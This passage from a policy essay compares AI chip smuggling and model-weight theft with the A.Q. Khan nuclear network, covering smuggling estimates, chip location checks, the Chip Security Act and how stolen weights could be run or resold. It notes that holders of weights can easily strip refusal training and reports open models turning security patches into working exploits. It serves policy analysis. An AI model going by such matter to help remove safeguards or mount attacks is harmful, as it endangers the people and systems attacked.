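and if 80 per cent did, it would be about 160,000. Epoch AI considers both rates possible, although a note to its report gives 60 per cent as the upper limit.

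It makes a second estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each is likely to sell in a year, then adding an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen. The median is about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

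For 2024 alone, CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China, with a median of 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and another in which smugglers set up real cloud companies and re-export part of what they buy. The online listings they found implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they call this information patchy and probably unreliable. They estimate that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training that year, with a median of 10 per cent. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the model, gave The Economist a range of one-tenth to one-half.

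The two studies agree fairly well once the different years are taken into account, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure to produce a third estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore have affected all three estimates.

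In 2023 Grunewald and Tim Fist correctly expected smuggling to grow, but they badly underestimated how much. It now seems very likely that smugglers have moved at least tens of thousands of chips. The total is less certain, and the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

### Tracking chips after they are sold

Location verification is the remedy with no counterpart in the Khan case. A centrifuge casing cannot report where it is, but a chip in a working server can answer a message. The usual method relies on the time the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond. If a trusted computer sends a question and receives the chip's reply *t* milliseconds later, the signal has travelled both ways, so the chip can be no more than

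100 × *t* kilometres

away. A reply that reaches Singapore within 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 km. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster, so he cannot make a distant chip seem close. The chip also has to prove its identity with a cryptographic key, or another machine could answer for it.

Delays in real networks make checks on a chip's location less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two nearby data centres it is in.

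Nvidia already has such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. It combines server data with signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use it to show American auditors which chips they have and where. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

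Fleet Intelligence would have caught the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a replica with a genuine sticker cannot pass a cryptographic check. It would have been slower to catch a buyer like Megaspeed. Huang told the Senate that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before setup, and that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes. A boxed chip cannot respond to the check, so officials would have to set a deadline for every chip to respond, and a smuggler could ship the chips to China before then. The tool would still identify the buyer whose chips were missing, and sellers could refuse that buyer's next order.

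Nvidia's requirement also leaves gaps. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and Nvidia has not said when the new rule will start. The rule applies to foreign cloud companies, whereas Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were American firms that bought chips and sent them abroad.

Honest companies will have to bear some of the burden of preventing smuggling. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, complained that the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly install Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool if it helped customers get their licences (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

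### Sellers, inspectors and informants

CNAS wants chip companies to check their customers more thoroughly and to make their distributors do the same. It also suggests that sellers notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner.

Such duties would have done little against Khan. SCOPE's aluminium supplier was selling ordinary metal to an ordinary factory, and some of Pakistan's suppliers reasoned that if they refused an order, a competitor would take it. The duties should work better for chips because Nvidia has few competitors. But they have to apply to each resale, because Megaspeed reportedly went on importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

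A company's checks also depend on who inside it makes the decision. Prosecutors allege that senior people at Super Micro tried to undo the holds that compliance staff had placed on shipments. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that American officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks too.

More inspectors would help BIS. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau had $55 million a year for export enforcement. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. But inspectors also need to know where to go, and they should arrive without much warning. IAEA inspectors did not visit the enrichment plant at Natanz until an Iranian opposition group had revealed it, and the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly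 prepared their dummy servers the day before an American official arrived.

Informants have the best record of all these remedies. Without sources inside Khan's network, nobody would have known which containers to take off the BBC China. In the Hao Global investigation, an employee secretly helped agents identify a batch of chips, and an undercover agent got into the warehouse where people were changing the labels.

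CNAS proposes to recruit more whistleblowers by paying them a share of the fines. The SEC, the American financial regulator, runs a similar programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Such rewards would avoid one of the problems of the Tinner case, in which the CIA did not want the evidence in court. Whistleblowers are paid only if the case succeeds, so they want the evidence to come out. A shell company may be unable to pay a fine, so rewards would be most useful for people who work at large server makers and distributors.

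### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some kind of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), and some reports describe that vote as the bill's passage, but by 4 December it was still not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and new limits on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the final text.

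The version the committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose signals that reveal a chip's location, or it could settle for periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists written assurances from companies as another option.

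These options differ greatly in strength. A written assurance is much like the end-user statements that Khan's suppliers and the chip smugglers falsified. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that a "periodic" inspection need not be a surprise, so a buyer could move anything incriminating beforehand. The alleged preparations for the Super Micro inspection support her objection.

The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account easy to believe.

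### Whether the controls work

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an April 2026 article from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smuggling is one reason, but the more important one is that developers can increasingly improve a model through better methods instead of more chips. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals. The article adds that a country can also benefit by putting smaller models to use quickly, and that Washington's policy changes have made it hard for allies to plan.

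Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, so its argument is strongest against the view that the controls will stop Chinese AI altogether. Defenders of the controls can reply that delay is valuable even if China eventually catches up.

Some evidence suggests that the controls do cause delay. CNAS reports that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, so developers there still depended heavily on American ones. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggling increased China's computing power by about half. Even with the smuggled chips, China had less than a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025. It is hard to know what share China would have had without the controls, but it accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before 2022.

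Better methods do not cancel out this disadvantage, because American companies can use them too. RAND cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a quarter as many chips as its rival would reach the same level roughly 16 months later, if both had the same methods and neither bought more chips. Distillation and smuggling would both shorten the delay. If the true number of smuggled chips is near the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, and the controls have delayed China much less than their supporters hope.

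The Khan affair also shows that the value of delay depends on what happens during it. Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not feed uranium into a centrifuge until 1999. Libya spent even longer without finishing a small cascade, and by then its government wanted better relations with the West and gave up the programme. Export controls on Pakistan only delayed its bomb somewhat. Much of Iran's and Libya's delay also came from poor parts and a lack of skilled people, which would not delay a Chinese company with a working Nvidia server.

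Chatham House would keep export controls but add other restrictions, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud and limits on what they can ask the models to do. Several restrictions together are harder to evade than one. But these measures apply only to models that stay on their developers' computers, and they would need the cooperation of allies who, according to the article, have reason to doubt that American policy will last.

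## What changes when the goods can be copied

Location checks work for chips because a chip can be in only one place. Most remedies for chip smuggling are useless against someone who copies model weights, because the copies can be in any number of places at once. But the copier still needs chips to run the model, and the number depends on what they want to do with it.

### A terabyte instead of a million parts

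Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so a connection that carries one gigabit a second can send the whole file in

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. Some real models are this large. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, gives 975 billion parameters for Inkling, an American open model, and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which at one byte each would take just over six hours to send.

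Libya's unfinished enrichment plant, by contrast, called for about a million parts, and its pipework alone weighed 200 tons.

A thief can copy model weights over a network, without taking them through a port where a customs officer might open a crate. The best place to catch the copying is the developer's own network, because a terabyte going out may stand out there and there is no later checkpoint. The developer can also limit how fast the servers that hold the weights send data out. At 10 megabits a second, copying a terabyte takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice.

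Seizing a stolen file doesn't undo the loss. When officials took five containers off the BBC China, Libya could not use the parts inside. Police who find stolen weights on a thief's computer have only one of the copies and, like the Swiss officials with the Tinner files, cannot be sure how many others exist. Removing public copies can still help a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers.

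Random inspections like those Grunewald and Fist proposed for chips don't help, because copying weights, like copying the network's drawings, leaves nothing missing.

Stolen model weights cost almost nothing to resell. The Khan network needed a separate set of parts for each customer, but a seller of weights can send the same file to ten buyers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a general point about technical knowledge, which is that after a single transfer the recipient can keep it, use it and pass it on. Every buyer can therefore become the seller's competitor, and the price may collapse. A thief who wants money has some reason to limit sales to a few buyers, but one who wants to do damage has no such reason.

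Intelligence agencies also lose a source of warning. *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, an essay by the Reed College political scientist Montgomery, says agencies detected the Khan network through its hardware. The network's customers all needed the same kinds of parts, so agencies learned what to look for, and they had followed the BBC China's cargo from the factory. Someone who copies a model doesn't have to order parts. Montgomery adds, however, that digital transfers can reveal a buyer's intentions if anyone detects them.

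### What the drawings left out

Iran had centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not feed uranium into a machine until 1999. Many scholars would attribute part of this delay to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files.

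*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on history and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A later generation would have the documents but would have to learn much of the work again.

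In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, Dennis attributes this partly to missing skill, though the designers were also trying new materials and methods. He adds that the Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and still needed four years to build the industry behind a bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it.

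Montgomery even argues that Khan's help slowed the countries that received it. The stolen plans were incomplete and described a complicated machine. In Pakistan they displaced work on a simpler centrifuge, and the country then took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple machines themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties and also received used and broken parts.

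The comparison between six years and two is weaker than it looks because, as Montgomery himself says, countries that ask for help often have the fewest engineers and workshops, so they might have been slow anyway. His earlier statistical work has a similar problem. A review of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, the 2013 book that included it, objects that he counted Russia, Britain and France as countries that succeeded without assistance. All three had benefited from the wartime bomb programme, through spies or by taking part in it.

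Other scholars think help with the most sensitive technology is very dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the political scientist Matthew Kroenig considered it a greater threat than low-level assistance, such as help with a power reactor. Iran eventually built thousands of P-1 centrifuges from the network's design, which supports his view. Its slow start may reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of skill, since Iran says it had only three researchers on the project until 1993.

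### Kemp's evidence that states could manage alone

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who had advised the State Department, questioned whether a country needed a supplier like Khan. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources.

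In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. In his view, the technical barrier had disappeared by the 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make the machines. He wants governments to concentrate on why countries seek nuclear weapons.

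Kemp's exceptions are Libya and possibly Iraq, which he thinks were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. A state still has to know how to run a research programme. This fits Libya's experience, because it had 20 assembled centrifuges but could not finish a cascade of nine.

Kemp and Montgomery disagree about how hard centrifuges are to build, but neither thinks a set of stolen drawings makes much difference by itself. Montgomery argues that a weak country cannot use the drawings properly, while Kemp argues that a capable country could do without them. Their arguments are less convincing about North Korea, which apparently chose the better P-2 design and built a plant with 2,000 machines by 2010. A good design may have saved years for a country with competent engineers and a reason to hurry.

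### Why weights are easier to use

A workshop with a centrifuge drawing still has to make each part accurately, whereas model weights are the finished product. Training a model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how to choose the data and what to do when a training run goes wrong. The weights already contain the results of that skill, so whoever loads the file benefits without having to learn it.

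Dennis describes a similar case in biology. When scientists began copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, so laboratories now only have to train staff to use it. A trained model is more like the machine than like the instructions for the original experiment.

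Running a model on different equipment is also fairly easy. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that moving a Chinese open model to American chips takes days, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model working on the day it came out. But those chipmakers had DeepSeek's cooperation. A thief may not know exactly how a private model's parts fit together, and may need software the developer wrote for its own data centres. An insider could copy that software too, and experienced engineers could probably reconstruct much of the rest. The delay would more likely be weeks or months than the 12 years Iran needed.

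Tacit knowledge still matters for what people do with the model. A chatbot can describe a laboratory procedure, but a novice may still perform it badly. But hacking takes place entirely on a computer, so a model can carry out many of the steps itself.

Copying also affects how much the buyer depends on the seller. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argued that the best way to break up networks like Khan's was to put pressure on the central supplier, because the customers lacked the skill to continue alone. Iran did go back to the network for parts and advice. A buyer of stolen weights, however, could use them without contacting the thief again. Sharma points to another kind of dependence: users of somebody else's model need the next release to keep up. A buyer of stolen weights would have the same need, because the theft provides only one model.

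### The chips needed for one copy

To run the model at a useful speed, its new owner needs chips with enough fast memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. For the one-terabyte model, the smallest number of H100s is therefore

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, or 13 whole chips.

That leaves only 40 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so most people would use two standard servers with 16 chips in total. One server of eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the model with 128 to spare. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory required, but would usually reduce quality somewhat.

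The owner also needs electricity, cooling, an engineer and standard software, none of which is hard to find. Chinese sellers were offering whole servers for around $300,000 in 2024. Even without smuggling, the American rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre rent roughly 760 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence, enough to hold 95 copies of the model. A criminal group elsewhere may be able to rent a server from an ordinary cloud company under a false name.

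A group willing to wait may not need a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less before. The small models are newer and more efficient rather than compressed copies of the old ones, but the effect for the user is much the same.

An attacker can use one copy of a model many times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack against a company's network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Still, an attacker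 can afford many failed attempts at these prices.

### Serving millions, or training a successor

A company that wants to sell access to the stolen model needs far more hardware. Suppose one server can produce 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, or about 173 million a day. Ten million customers who each use 10,000 tokens a day would need 100 billion tokens a day, or about 580 servers with more than 4,600 chips. These chips are scarce even for companies that can buy them legally. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

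Training a successor takes even more computing. Epoch AI estimates how many operations were used to train some well-known models, though it labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The table shows how long the same computing would take at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, about the full speed of an H100 or H200. Real training runs are considerably slower.

| Model | Estimated operations | One server of eight chips | 10,000 chips |
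|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 23 years | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 260 years | 76 days |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 years | 19 months |

A Chinese company can rent up to 760 chips in one place without a licence. Training a model like GPT-5 on them would take almost three years, but training Kimi K2.5 would take about three months, so the limit is less of an obstacle to a developer with efficient methods.

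A thief could adapt the stolen model with only a small fraction of the computing that went into training it. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The thief could also use distillation, training another model on the stolen model's answers, with no company monitoring the questions or blocking the account.

Chip controls can therefore do a good deal to limit a company that wants to turn stolen weights into a large business or a better model. They can do very little to stop a criminal gang or small terrorist group that wants one working copy, and hardly more to stop an intelligence agency that wants a few dozen copies for hacking. Centrifuges were almost the reverse, because a small buyer could do nothing with a single machine and only a plant with hundreds or thousands of them was dangerous.

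China falls in between. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly right, Chinese companies already have enough chips to offer a stolen model to many millions of people. But they could not use the same servers for training while running the model, so the controls would still constrain them.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

Stolen weights are most valuable while nobody outside the developer has anything as good. Once an open model is equally capable, that advantage ends because anyone can download a substitute. The lag between the best closed and open models therefore indicates roughly how long a stolen frontier model will keep its advantage.

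Most estimates from 2026 put the best open models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. It had found a gap of about three months the previous October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models could complete. The most recent estimate is also the shortest. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

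In April, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, found a larger gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of test may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

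A leading model can lose its position within weeks. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public comparison of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Only weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 had been among the best in the world. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights later that month, so anyone who had stolen Opus 4.8 at its peak would then have had a model that, at least by that ranking, was no better than one available for free.

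A thief who took an unreleased model would have a longer lead. But the thief would also need time to prepare the operation, copy the file and get it running, perhaps on unfamiliar equipment. If this took six months, much of the model's commercial value might be gone before the thief's first customer used it. Good security can therefore help a developer even if it cannot stop a determined intruder forever, because each month of delay makes the stolen copy less valuable.

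Centrifuge designs stay useful much longer than model weights. Kemp wrote that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' industrial abilities have grown, according to Nextgov. Khan sold P-1 drawings to Iran in 1987, when his own laboratory was already moving to a better machine, and Iran was still building centrifuges from the P-1 design twenty years later.

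### Misuse after the lead is gone

Many people who worry about stolen or published weights think it doesn't matter how the model ranks against others. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model that can do it, even if better models exist. AISI calls the release of a dangerous open model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Recent evidence from hacking supports this view. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open model in October 2026 on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, about half a year behind the best model overall. That same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

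The danger from a particular model can still fall as defenders improve. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Both arguments apply mainly to hacking, because a software company can fix a flaw and send everyone an update, but nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons.

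The months before an open model catches up give defenders such as hospitals time to prepare, though the delay helps little if they don't use it. AISI, which also describes the gap this way, measured it at four to seven months for hacking in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A theft would take that time away, perhaps without defenders knowing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cautions that the gap between release dates does not show how quickly a particular attacker could find a substitute or how quickly anyone could put a defence in place.

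If open models keep catching up, the risk of permanent misuse is a stronger reason to oppose publishing dangerous weights than to worry about theft in particular. For example, a theft in March would give criminals an ability they could otherwise have downloaded in September. Attacks during those six months could be serious, but the ability would have become permanently available anyway.

That reasoning holds only if developers keep publishing models that match the leading ones in every dangerous skill, and they may not. A joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest closed models at hacking, despite its high place in general rankings. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work, a stolen copy of a leading model might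 have no free substitute for years, and would stay valuable and dangerous for much longer.
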